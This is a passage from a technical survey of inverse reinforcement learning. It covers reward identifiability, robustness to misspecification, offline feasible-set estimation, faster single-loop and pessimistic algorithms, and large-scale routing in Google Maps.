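Solving the two equations gives D = 0.76. The first reward difference is then 0 and the second is 1, as in the true reward. With only one expert, D would have been undetermined.

Watching an expert in a second environment also works. If the door out of B has jammed there, only a constant Φ fits both sets of demonstrations. But a second discount factor does not help with the courier who always alternates between depots and customers, because a bonus at every customer adds the same total to every route at any discount factor.

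Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies do not cause large errors in the answer. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, a 1 per cent error in the patient expert's estimated probability of staying in B changes D by about 0.01. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes D by 0.89, which is more than D's true value.

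A single expert with a known deadline can also be enough, if the reward stays the same over time and the analyst knows the reward at the end. Only that final reward follows the last decision, so the last decision reveals how rewards differ between actions, and earlier decisions link rewards across states. Cao and colleagues show that d + 1 decisions are enough if every action has a deterministic outcome and the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps. In the two-state world, that means two decisions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts.

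### Which uses tolerate which errors

These results concern recovering the reward itself, which not every user needs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues had proposed judging ambiguity in the reward by its effect on a given use. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) collect the facts needed to apply this test when the reward may also depend on the next state. Such a reward can be changed by redistribution as well as shaping. Redistribution changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps their average after each action the same. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and a positive scale factor.

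Perfect knowledge of a soft-optimal expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. These transformations do not change how policies rank in the same environment, so the expert's policy determines the ranking of every policy, including bad ones. A hospital would need this ranking to compare two treatment protocols that its physicians do not use. An exactly optimal expert's policy shows only which policy is best, so the hospital could get the comparison wrong. Neither kind of expert provides enough information to determine what to do under new dynamics.

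To say how wrong a reward is, one needs a distance between rewards. The obvious choice, subtracting one from the other entry by entry, misleads badly. Multiplying a reward by a million changes no decision but moves it far away, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together and recommend opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance, which takes three steps:

1. From all the versions of a reward that shaping and redistribution can produce, take the one with the smallest entries, measured by the sum of squares.
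2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The STARC distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. It depends on the dynamics, so the distance between the two-state world's true reward and the shaped version with Φ(B) = 10 is 0 in the original world but 0.86 once the door has jammed. EPIC, an earlier distance by Gleave and colleagues (2021), is also unaffected by shaping and scale, but it does not use the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate argue against using EPIC for this kind of analysis.

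### A slightly wrong model of the expert

Every IRL method assumes a behavioural model, a rule for how the expert chooses actions given its reward. Skalse and Abate call a model robust if using a slightly wrong version of it still guarantees that the recovered reward is close to the true one. They prove that the usual models lack several such guarantees.

If the analyst's assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee of a STARC distance below 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions affect the next state. In the two-state world, suppose the expert's true reward is 0 for staying in A, −90 for moving to B, 10 for staying in B and 100 for moving back to A. These rewards are pure shaping at γ = 0.9, so the expert has no preference and acts at random. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.89 could explain this behaviour with the rewards 0, −89, 11 and 100, which are pure shaping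 at that discount factor. But an agent that discounts these rewards at 0.9 will collect 110 by staying in B forever and only 100 by moving to A and staying there, so it prefers B even though the expert had no preference. Shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor they were built for, and at 0.9 the analyst's rewards leave 1 extra point for every step that ends in B.

Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem through redistribution. Suppose an expert is indifferent about taking a gamble that leads to L or R with equal probability. An analyst who believes that L has a probability of 0.51 can explain the indifference with a reward of 98 for L and −102 for R. In the real environment, the gamble loses 2 on average under this reward, so an agent trained on it will avoid the gamble. Offline methods are vulnerable to this error because they must estimate the dynamics from the log.

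The third result concerns errors in the policy itself, which are unavoidable with a finite number of demonstrations. Skalse and Abate show that, in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, nearly opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies. Suppose one soft-optimal expert receives a reward of 0.01 for staying in B and another receives −0.01. The STARC distance between their rewards is 1, but the first stays 50.4 per cent of the time and the second 49.6 per cent, so telling them apart takes tens of thousands of visits.

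A wrong temperature, by contrast, is harmless. It makes the analyst misjudge how random the expert is, which only rescales the reward.

These theorems describe the worst case over a very large class of rewards, and the examples need either huge rewards that nearly cancel or preferences so weak that the expert is nearly indifferent. In the original two-state world, an analyst who treats moving as an anchor action and wrongly assumes γ = 0.8 gets 1.04 for staying in B and −0.04 for staying in A, close to the true 1 and 0, because the anchor rules out the large shaping terms. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward. Estimates from ordinary data can also be sensitive to the discount factor. Rust's estimate of how fast a bus's operating cost rises grew 27-fold when he set the discount factor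 to zero.

### Why human demonstrations make this worse

Simulated experts usually follow the assumed model, so benchmark scores provide little information about these errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to measurable differences between human data and data from the standard models. Most IRL methods assume that people have a constant discount factor and are indifferent to risk. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so a one-day delay matters more today than a year from now, and that they often care about risk. Even within the standard model, published estimates of human discount rates vary widely.

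One response is to model human behaviour more accurately. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the recovered reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved. These results are more hopeful than the theorems, though no model of human behaviour will ever be exact.

Another response is to learn the model of the person along with the reward. Shah and colleagues tried learning the two in separate steps in 2019 and ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown in 2018 that learning both at once from the same behaviour has a deeper problem, because a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation will always have bad solutions available. For instance, a person who keeps losing at chess might be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose, and the games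 alone are consistent with both.

### All the rewards that fit

An analyst can also decline to choose. Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward under which the expert is optimal. A user can then pick from the set, or check whether all its members agree on some decision. The original definition required the expert's action to be optimal in every state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, ask only for the highest expected return from the starting states:

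feasible set = {r : J(π_E; r) = max_π J(π; r)},

where J is the expected return over H steps and π_E is the expert's policy, which they take to be deterministic. The change suits offline data, because a log contains no record of what the expert would do in states the expert never reaches.

Even this set cannot be determined when the log covers only part of the environment. Suppose the log shows the expert moving from A to B and staying there, and a candidate reward gives −1 for choosing to leave A and +1 for each further step in B. If the "stay" action keeps the agent in A, leaving is worth the penalty, and the candidate is consistent with the expert's behavior. If "stay" also takes the agent from A to B, the expert should have chosen it to avoid the penalty, and the candidate is ruled out. The log never shows anyone choosing "stay" in A, so more data of this kind cannot establish whether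 the candidate belongs to the set.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets that bracket the true one. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model that agrees with the log, and the outer set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such model. The candidate with the charge is in the outer set but not the inner one. With full coverage, the two sets are equal.

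With demonstrations alone, the inner set is very restrictive. Lazzati and colleagues prove that each reward in it must, in every state the expert visits, give the expert's action at least as high a reward as any other action. These rewards can't represent an expert who accepts a lower reward now for a higher one later, and the ability to represent that trade-off is much of what separates a reward from a rule for copying. They describe IRL in this situation as close to behaviour cloning. Data that also include where another action leads can relax the restriction for that action, if it leads somewhere different.

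### How much data a log must contain

Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for estimating these sets. Both use expert demonstrations and a second dataset collected by another policy. That policy must have some chance of taking the expert's action in each state the expert visits, but it need not cover other states or actions.

IRLO estimates the transition probabilities by counting and computes the two sets as if those estimates were exact. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the failure probability δ, it reaches accuracy ε with about

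H³ZS / ε²

trajectories from the second log, where S is the number of states it can reach at a single step and Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step it can reach. The log must also be large enough to show every reachable combination at least once. If the rarest has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a trajectory, seeing it with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 trajectories. The number of demonstrations depends on rare visits in the same way but not on ε, because a deterministic expert reveals the action for a state in a single visit.

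PIRLO adds pessimism. It draws a confidence region around the estimated transition probabilities and admits a reward to the inner set only if the expert's action looks best even when the region's least favourable model applies to it and the most favourable model applies to the alternative. It drops a reward from the outer set only if the expert's action loses with those roles reversed. With high probability, everything in the inner set is then truly feasible and everything outside the outer set is not, even when the log is small. This certainty adds a term of about

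H⁶S / (ρε²),

where ρ is the smallest probability with which the second log covers any step of the expert's behaviour. Doubling the horizon multiplies the term by 64. Lazzati and colleagues do not know whether a better algorithm could avoid this cost.

Checking whether a reward belongs to either set takes on the order of HS²A operations, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, with an extra logarithmic factor for PIRLO. PIRLO can therefore be used to check other IRL methods by classifying the rewards they propose as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on highway driving data.

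In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) had already studied the offline problem with the older definition of the feasible set. As Lazzati and colleagues describe it, their method applies pessimism to the rewards, so that no estimated reward exceeds the true one. The expert is then nearly optimal if the policy that generated the logged data is close enough to the expert's. Lazzati and colleagues object that training on such rewards is safe only if the data cover everything an agent could reach.

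### Large state spaces need a weaker goal

All of these rates grow with the number of states. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this growth in linear Markov decision processes, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features, so the number of samples depends on d instead. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that, even in these processes, learning the feasible set requires a number of questions to the expert that grows in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the analyst can ask for the expert's action in any state. The earlier grid of six dimensions with 50 bins each would require billions of questions.

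The obstacle is having to learn the expert's policy, because the expert's action in a single unexamined state may be the only one that rules out a reward. If the analyst already knows the policy, about H⁵d²/ε² episodes of exploration are enough, regardless of the number of states, again omitting logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ. The linear structure can also leave only one linear reward in the set, which is zero everywhere. This happens if no linear score separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the alternatives at any time step.

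Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace membership with a score. A reward's compatibility depends on how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under it:

gap(r) = max_π J(π; r) − J(π_E; r).

The feasible set contains the rewards with a gap of exactly zero. CATY-IRL estimates the gap for a given reward and classifies the reward as compatible if the gap is small enough. It requires only the expert's average return, not the expert's behavior in each state. With linear rewards, that return depends on average feature counts, which Abbeel and Ng used in 2004 to bound the number of demonstrations needed, independent of the number of states.

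In linear environments, CATY-IRL's data requirement does not depend on the number of states. In environments without that structure, Lazzati and colleagues prove that any algorithm for this task needs at least about

H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

episodes, and CATY-IRL matches this up to logarithmic factors.

The weaker goal lets a user reject bad rewards but not identify the true one, because the all-zero reward and every shaped version of the true reward also have a gap of zero. CATY-IRL also explores the environment to learn the dynamics, so its guarantee doesn't apply to an analyst who has only a fixed log.

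### What happens when someone trains on the reward

The proofs concern small or linear environments, and nobody can compute a feasible set for a neural reward over camera images. Training a new policy on the recovered reward tests that reward directly, but scoring the policy requires the true reward or some other measure of success, so the expert is usually simulated. In earlier tests, policies retrained on guided cost learning's reward did well at placing plates but poorly at pouring, and AIRL's state-only reward only partly transferred to the ant with two disabled legs.

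Work on rewards from human feedback has found the same weakness. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), McKinney and colleagues showed in 2023 that rewards learned alongside a policy can fail to train a new one that starts from a different random seed. The 2025 study corrects a designer's flawed reward instead of inferring one from demonstrations. In the same test, new policies trained on its corrected rewards came close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. With much longer training, the pandemic policy improved further but the glucose policy got worse. The study recommends retraining for about as many steps as were used to train the reward. That limit is awkward because a reward meant to describe what someone wants should still work when a policy trains for longer.

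*IR³* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It recovers rewards from language models by comparing an expert model's outputs with those of a starting model. A policy trained on the recovered reward scored 4.41 on the true reward, compared with 2.15 for the starting model and 4.55 for the expert. That is 94 per cent of the expert's improvement, while plain imitation of the expert's outputs gained 68 per cent. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, scored slightly higher, at 4.52. The test shows that a policy trained on the recovered reward can nearly match the expert, but not how the reward would perform in a new setting, where the ambiguity matters.

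### Ambiguity, coverage or optimisation

A poor score in a retraining test can have several causes, each needing a different remedy. Scoring both the new policy and the expert on the recovered reward as well as the true one helps identify the cause.

| New policy's score on the recovered reward | New policy's score on the true reward | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Below the expert's | Low | Optimisation: training has not found the behaviour that the reward favours |
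| At least equal to the expert's | Low, even in the original environment | Coverage: the reward is wrong where the demonstrations gave no evidence |
| At least equal to the expert's | Good in the original environment, low after a change | Ambiguity, or poor coverage of states that the change makes reachable |

More demonstrations from the original environment can distinguish the two causes in the last row, because they reduce errors from poor coverage but not the shaping ambiguity. Removing that ambiguity requires an anchor action or a second environment.

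Optimisation can fail even when the reward is correct. If a learner must make ten correct choices between two actions before it receives any reward, random exploration succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. A shaping term that rewards progress makes the right policy much easier to find. During IRL, the demonstrations or a gradually changing reward may have guided the original policy past this difficulty, but a new policy starts without that help.

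Stronger optimisation can also make a coverage failure worse, because a policy that searches more widely is more likely to find states where the reward is too high. The glucose result fits this pattern, since longer training should have helped if the problem had been a weak optimiser.

*CriticHack* (2026) shows a similar effect on a physical robot, although its rewards come from a learned visual model instead of IRL. The researchers took a policy trained by supervised learning on a drawer task and trained it further on the visual reward. In 120 trials of each policy, successes rose from 13 to 21, which is within the margin of error, but failures involving the wrong object rose from 10 to 29, which is outside it. Three more training runs on the same robot with a re-rendered version of the reward produced 22 successes and 13 wrong-object failures. This suggests that the original reward, not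 the optimiser, caused the extra failures.

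## 2022 to 2025: Making the inner loop cheaper

Q-function methods removed the inner loop, but the rewards they return depend on the dynamics of the expert's environment. From 2022, several groups returned to an explicit reward network and an ordinary policy optimiser, and tried to reduce the policy training that each reward update requires. An explicit reward is easier to restrict to states, to fit to demonstrations from several environments and to reuse on a new task. Learning one is slow because the learner must update the policy after every change in the reward and find by trial and error where each new reward is high.

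### One policy step for each reward step

Zeng and colleagues look for the reward parameters θ that make the demonstrations most likely:

L(θ) = E_E[Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t)],

where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for the reward r_θ. As in maximum entropy IRL, the gradient is the expert's expected discounted sum of reward gradients minus that of π_θ, which the inner loop used to compute. Their algorithm, ML-IRL, uses a partly adapted policy in its place. Each iteration has four steps:

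1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with the softmax of that Q-function.
3. Sample one trajectory from the demonstrations and one from the new policy, and add up the reward gradients along each.
4. Move θ a small step in the direction of the difference.

A single policy improvement can remove most of the error in the gradient. In the earlier two-state example, the weight had reached its true value of 1 while the policy was still the one for a weight of 0.5, which produced a false gradient of 2.1. One exact round of steps 1 and 2 raises the policy's discounted count from 3.9 to 5.9, close to the soft-optimal policy's 6.0, and reduces the false gradient to about 0.1.

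The policy stays close to optimal for the current reward only if the reward changes slowly. Zeng and colleagues show that each iteration multiplies the error in the Q-function by at most γ, then adds an amount proportional to the latest reward step. The error therefore settles at no more than ten times that amount with γ = 0.9, and no more than a hundred times with γ = 0.99. For this reason, they update the reward on a slower timescale than the policy, with a reward step size that shrinks as the planned number of iterations K grows.

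With the best choice of step size, the average error in the policy's log-probabilities and the average squared gradient both fall in proportion to 1/√K, so making them ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many iterations. Training is guaranteed to approach a point where the likelihood is flat. For a linear reward, that point is the global optimum, but for a neural network it may be a poor local solution. The guarantee also doesn't resolve the shaping ambiguity.

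The term "single loop" also understates the work in step 1. Evaluating a policy in the two-state world means solving two linear equations, but for a simulated robot it is a separate learning problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2022 guarantee assumes accurate soft Q-values, whereas the practical implementation estimates them with several SAC updates and does not reach that accuracy.

### Imitation and transfer results

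Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on MuJoCo tasks with a single expert trajectory and six random seeds. The closest competitor was f-IRL, which fits a state-only reward by reducing a divergence between the states the expert and learner visit.

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only | ML-IRL, state-action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2816 | 2981 | 3075 | 3090 | 3122 | 3593 |
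| Half-cheetah | 3302 | 4176 | 4376 | 4473 | 4087 | 5098 |
| Walker | 1113 | 3961 | 4464 | 4380 | 4505 | 5344 |
| Ant | 1154 | 4363 | 4572 | 4675 | 4984 | 5926 |
| Humanoid | 3016 | 5227 | 5244 | 5390 | 5241 | 5351 |

ML-IRL's lead over f-IRL is small on most tasks, so the imitation scores alone are a weak argument for it. Zeng and colleagues couldn't reproduce IQ-Learn's published scores on ant and humanoid, so they reported the ones from its original paper.

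The transfer test, which reuses AIRL's healthy and disabled ants, is closer to the purpose of an explicit reward. In one variant, the researchers learned a reward on the healthy ant and used it to train a new policy on the disabled one. In the other, they ran IRL directly on the disabled ant, using demonstrations from the healthy one.

| Variant | IQ-Learn | AIRL | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only | True reward |
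|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry over the reward | −1.0 | 130.3 | 156.5 | 187.7 | 320.2 |
| Carry over the demonstrations | −11.8 | −5.4 | 188.9 | 221.5 | 320.2 |

The recovered reward gave 59 per cent of the score available from the true reward. This is better than AIRL's result, though the AIRL figure matches the 2017 score to the decimal, so it is probably not from a new run. Transferring the demonstrations worked better than transferring the reward, perhaps because IRL could then correct the reward in states that only the disabled ant reaches.

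### Guarantees for neural rewards

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues extended the analysis to rewards and Q-functions represented by two-layer neural networks. Their single-loop algorithm makes one stochastic update to the Q-network for each reward update. As a network becomes very wide, its output becomes nearly linear in its weights during training, which makes the likelihood problem nearly concave again. In that limit, a flat point is also a global optimum.

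The bound for this algorithm is about 1/ε⁸ steps to reach accuracy ε, so halving the error multiplies the steps by 256. A nested version, in which the number of Q-network updates grows by one each round, needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds. Its updates total roughly the square of the number of rounds, which is also of order 1/ε⁸. Removing the inner loop therefore does not reduce the order of the worst-case bound on Q-network updates.

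Zhang and colleagues conclude that their algorithm can recover the true reward if the analyst has an anchor action. But the inequality they prove bounds the difference in likelihood between the true and learned rewards, and Skalse and Abate's results show that nearly equal policies can come from very different rewards. The experiments also do not closely follow the theory, since they use networks with 64 units per layer and train the policy for ten episodes before each reward update. With one demonstration and three seeds, the method scored 5075 on half-cheetah, almost the expert's 5098.

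### Limiting how far the reward moves

ML-IRL's convergence result covers only the average over many iterations, so a single reward step can still reduce the likelihood. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) aim to guarantee improvement at every step by limiting reward updates much as TRPO limits policy updates.

Suppose the policy π_old is soft-optimal for the current reward. The likelihood of a new reward r depends on how the policy would respond to it, which is expensive to find out. Chen and colleagues hold the policy fixed and use a surrogate:

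ℓ_old(r) = (expert's return under r) − (return plus entropy of π_old under r).

At the current reward, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true likelihood. Further away it is too optimistic, because it ignores the policy's response. They prove that

ℓ(r) ≥ ℓ_old(r) − C · max |r − r_old|,

where C depends on the discount factor, the number of actions and the size of the rewards. Choosing the reward that maximises the right-hand side can never reduce the likelihood, provided that the policy optimisation is exact.

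However, this rule never changes the reward. The discounted visits of each policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), so changing the reward by at most x can raise the surrogate by at most 2x/(1 − γ). The penalty is larger, because C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the possible gain is 20x and the penalty is about 111,000x. The current reward therefore always maximizes the bound, and the likelihood "improves" only in that it does not fall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and makes the updates too small. In any case, Zeng and colleagues had shown that the gradient of the likelihood changes smoothly with θ, so a sufficiently small exact gradient step already increases the likelihood.

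The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces C with an adjustable coefficient. It measures how much the reward changes on a sample of state-action pairs, then raises the coefficient when the change is well above a target and lowers it when well below. It runs several rounds of SAC between reward updates. Adjusting the coefficient is a sensible way to control the step size, but the guarantee does not cover it.

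With one demonstration and five runs, PIRO matched or exceeded the expert on four of five MuJoCo tasks. On the ant task it scored 5967, against 5383 for ML-IRL and 5926 for the expert. Its gains were larger in mazes that an ant must cross. In the smallest maze PIRO scored 25.7, while the next best method scored 11.9 and the expert 35.6. But PIRO was among the slowest methods, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

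The size of these gains is hard to judge because the same baseline can score very differently in different papers. In Chen and colleagues' runs, f-IRL scored 980 on ant, although Zeng and colleagues had reported 4572 with demonstrations from the same source. Chen and colleagues standardised batch sizes and training steps, which may have hurt methods tuned for other settings. They also tested reward transfer on a lunar lander with added wind, and showed mostly successful landings and some failures but reported no scores.

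### Starting from the expert's states

Small reward steps save computation, but they do not help a learner that cannot find any reward. For example, an episode might consist of 20 left-or-right choices through a binary tree in which only one of about a million leaves gives a reward. The expert always reaches that leaf, but a learner that explores without using the demonstrations will need hundreds of thousands of episodes on average to find it. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a standard IRL algorithm needs at least on the order of |A|^T interactions to bring the gap between its return and the expert's down to half the maximum possible return, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the length of the episode.

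The demonstrations show which states a good policy visits, so the learner can avoid this search. Swamy and colleagues therefore start the learner's practice episodes in states from the demonstrations. In the tree, the learner can begin one step from the end of the expert's path and try both choices. It then begins two steps from the end, tries both choices there, and follows the choice it has already learned for the last step. By continuing backward in this way, it can solve a tree with a million leaves in forty short trials.

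Their first algorithm, MMDP, works backwards in this way and trains a separate policy for each time step. Because the true reward is unknown, each stage is a small contest between the policy and a reward chosen to expose its differences from the expert. A second algorithm, NRMM, trains one policy for all time steps. It picks a random time, resets to an expert state from that time, takes a random action and follows the current policy to the end of the episode. Both need about

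T³|A|² / ε²

interactions per iteration to reach accuracy ε, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and rewards. For 50 binary choices and ε = 0.1, this is 50 million before the logarithm, against 10¹⁵ leaves.

Always practising from the expert's states weakens the guarantee about the final policy, because the learner gets little practice in the states its own mistakes lead to. If its average training error is ε, its return can fall short of the expert's by an amount proportional to εT², and Swamy and colleagues construct examples where this happens. Standard IRL trains on the learner's own states, so its shortfall grows only in proportion to T.

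Swamy and colleagues' practical method, FILTER, mixes the two. Each episode starts from an expert state with probability α and otherwise starts normally. The learned policy's return falls short of the expert's by at most the smaller of the two bounds, but each bound depends on the training error on its own set of starting states. Swamy and colleagues could not prove that training on the mixture makes either error small.

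They ran FILTER on five simulated control tasks with 25 demonstrations and 10 random seeds. The main baseline was an improved version of GAIL. On four of the five tasks, two variants of FILTER found strong policies with fewer interactions than this baseline and beat behaviour cloning. Starting half the episodes from an expert state worked best for walking and running. Starting every episode from an expert state worked better in two large mazes, where exploration is hardest.

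The need for resets is the obstacle to wider use. A simulator can usually start a robot from any recorded position and velocity, but people can't put a real robot directly into some of those states, such as the middle of a backflip.

### Competing with the expert instead of the best policy

In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) keep the idea of practising near the expert but drop the resets. To imitate the expert, the inner policy only has to score as well as the expert does under the current reward. Suppose that in the binary tree, this reward gives 1 at the expert's leaf and 2 at some other leaf. A standard inner loop searches the whole tree for the 2, then searches again when the next reward moves the 2 elsewhere, although a policy that gets the 1 would be good enough.

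A short proof shows that this is enough. Let the algorithm run for N rounds, with reward f_i and policy π_i in round i, and let J be the expected return.

1. The true reward is one of the rewards the algorithm may choose. The learner's average shortfall under the true reward is therefore no larger than under the single reward that makes the average shortfall greatest.
2. A good online learning rule for choosing rewards, such as gradient ascent, does almost as well over many rounds as that single reward would have done.
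3. The average shortfall under the true reward is therefore at most the average of J(π_E; f_i) − J(π_i; f_i), plus a term that vanishes as N grows.

The policy optimiser only has to do at least as well as the expert on average across the rewards it is given, without finding the best policy for any of them.

This weakens the classical meaning of the reward. Maximum-likelihood IRL looks for a reward under which the expert is soft-optimal. Here the expert may be far from optimal under every reward in the sequence, and the guarantee covers only the return of a policy chosen at random from the N policies. The theorem does not guarantee that retraining on the final f_i will produce a good policy.

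To build such an optimiser, Ren and colleagues train Q-functions on a mixture of the learner's and the expert's transitions in their model-free algorithm, HyPE. Their other algorithm, HyPER, uses the mixture to fit a dynamics model. They report that both consistently outperformed FILTER and IQ-Learn on continuous control tasks. In a later comparison by Chen and colleagues, HyPE also beat FILTER on eight of nine tasks, but FILTER scored close to zero or below on most MuJoCo tasks, perhaps because it was poorly suited to a single demonstration or to the chosen settings.

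Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, make a similar change with a few lines of code. They add expert transitions to SAC's training data and also use the expert's next action when computing the value of the next state. If the learner's proposed action there has a Q-value of 2 and the expert's has 8, an ordinary update uses 2, while theirs uses log(e² + e⁸), which is just over 8. The value of the expert's path therefore reaches earlier states before the policy has learned to follow it. With both changes, the learner reached 70 per cent of the expert's performance 2.1 times faster than maximum entropy IRL with SAC on half-cheetah and 18 times faster on hopper.

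### Offline algorithms inside an online loop

Adding expert data shows the learner where to go but does not stop it from trying everything else. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) address this in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by borrowing pessimism from offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which either assign low values to actions that the logged data does not support or avoid those actions. In the binary tree, a pessimistic Q-function gives untried branches a low value, so the learner follows the expert's path without visiting the others.

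The overall method still acts in the environment. In each round, an offline algorithm trains a policy on the stored data under the current reward. The learner then runs that policy, uses the new trajectories to update the reward, and adds them to the stored data so that it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

Wu and colleagues counted how many rounds each version needed to reach 90 per cent of the expert's performance and stay there for five rounds. The first row uses SAC with expert data but no pessimism. The other rows use offline algorithms, which limit unsupported actions. CQL penalises the Q-values of such actions, IQL updates values using only recorded actions, AWAC fits a policy to the better recorded actions, and LB-SAC uses an ensemble of Q-functions.

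| Inner algorithm | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

The pessimistic algorithms were faster than SAC in 14 of 16 cases, sometimes by a factor of nearly 100. The exceptions were IQL and LB-SAC on half-cheetah. Algorithms that did well in ordinary offline learning tended to do well here too, but the correlation of 0.61 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so a practitioner would still have to test the algorithm on the task. The experiments used about 64 demonstrations per task, many more than the single trajectory in the ML-IRL tests, and the safe region around the data would be narrower with fewer. Wu and colleagues add that staying near the expert may be the wrong aim if the learner can't imitate the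 expert and has to reach the same goal in a different way.

### Routing in Google Maps

Trial and error is unnecessary when the dynamics are known and planning takes little compute. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied IRL to a road network with 200 million states, over 600 times as many as in the Pittsburgh taxi study, which modelled roads in the same way. The demonstrations were trips people made while using the app's navigation.

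For routing, learning a reward is also more practical than learning a Q-function, because a table of Q-values would need a separate copy for each of 200 million destinations. The system computes the reward once for every segment, stores the results and answers each request with a fast graph search.

The classical maximum entropy method still needs soft values for each destination during training. It normally sets these to minus infinity everywhere except the destination, and correct values then spread outwards one segment per sweep. Barnes and colleagues start instead from the reward of the best route, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. Suppose a driver has three routes with rewards of −10, −11 and −12. The soft value is log(e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹¹ + e⁻¹²), or about −9.6, so starting at −10 leaves little to correct.

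Their main algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), makes only H sweeps from that starting point. It assumes the driver chooses the next H turns randomly, in the soft-optimal way, and then follows the best route to the destination. A larger H requires more computation. With H = 0, the driver always takes the best route, as in the older method of maximum margin planning. With H = 1, the algorithm becomes a form of Bayesian IRL, and with unlimited H it becomes maximum entropy IRL.

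To fit the problem into memory, the researchers divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model. They also merged road segments that offer no choice of turn. They split the few junctions with unusually many exits, because one such junction increases the storage needed for all the others.

The table shows the percentage of car trips in a set of metropolitan areas where the predicted route exactly matched the driver's. The second column of figures gives results for a reward made up of a neural network plus a sparse linear term.

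| Method | Linear reward | Network plus sparse linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning (H = 0) | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian IRL (H = 1) | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy IRL (unlimited H) | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 50.3 |

The existing kind of reward, travel time with hand-designed penalties, scored 42.7 per cent. A richer reward added about five percentage points, and allowing for some randomness in the driver's choices added about three. RHIP beat the other probabilistic methods by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so its main benefit is control over how much computation planning takes. Worldwide, exact matches for driving rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent. Barnes and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 15.9 per cent, compared with 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers.

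This is the largest demonstration of an explicit reward in use, reusing one reward across millions of destinations. Unlike the disabled-ant experiment, it does not test the reward under changed dynamics. The approach also relies on a complete map, deterministic transitions and a shortest-path algorithm, none of which is usually available for a robot with continuous joints.

### Does imitation need interaction?

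All of these methods except the routing system act in an environment during training. The usual justification, which Ren and colleagues give, is that errors compound in offline imitation. Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is at most εT. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, one disagreement can reduce the total reward by up to 2T, so the expected loss is at most 2εT².

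In 2024, Foster and colleagues took up the opposing case, which starts from the loss that cloning minimises. They considered log loss, the negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions. A simple version of the argument assumes a deterministic expert and a list of M deterministic policies that includes the expert's. A policy that gets even one demonstrated action wrong has infinite log loss, so the learner must pick a policy that matches every action in the n demonstrations.

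Now consider a policy that would disagree with the expert somewhere in a fraction p of the expert's episodes. It survives n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). Summing over all M candidates shows that, with probability 1 − δ, the chosen policy has

p ≤ log(M/δ) / n.

In all other episodes, the policy behaves exactly like the expert and earns the same return. Its expected loss is therefore at most 2T log(M/δ)/n, which grows linearly with T rather than quadratically.

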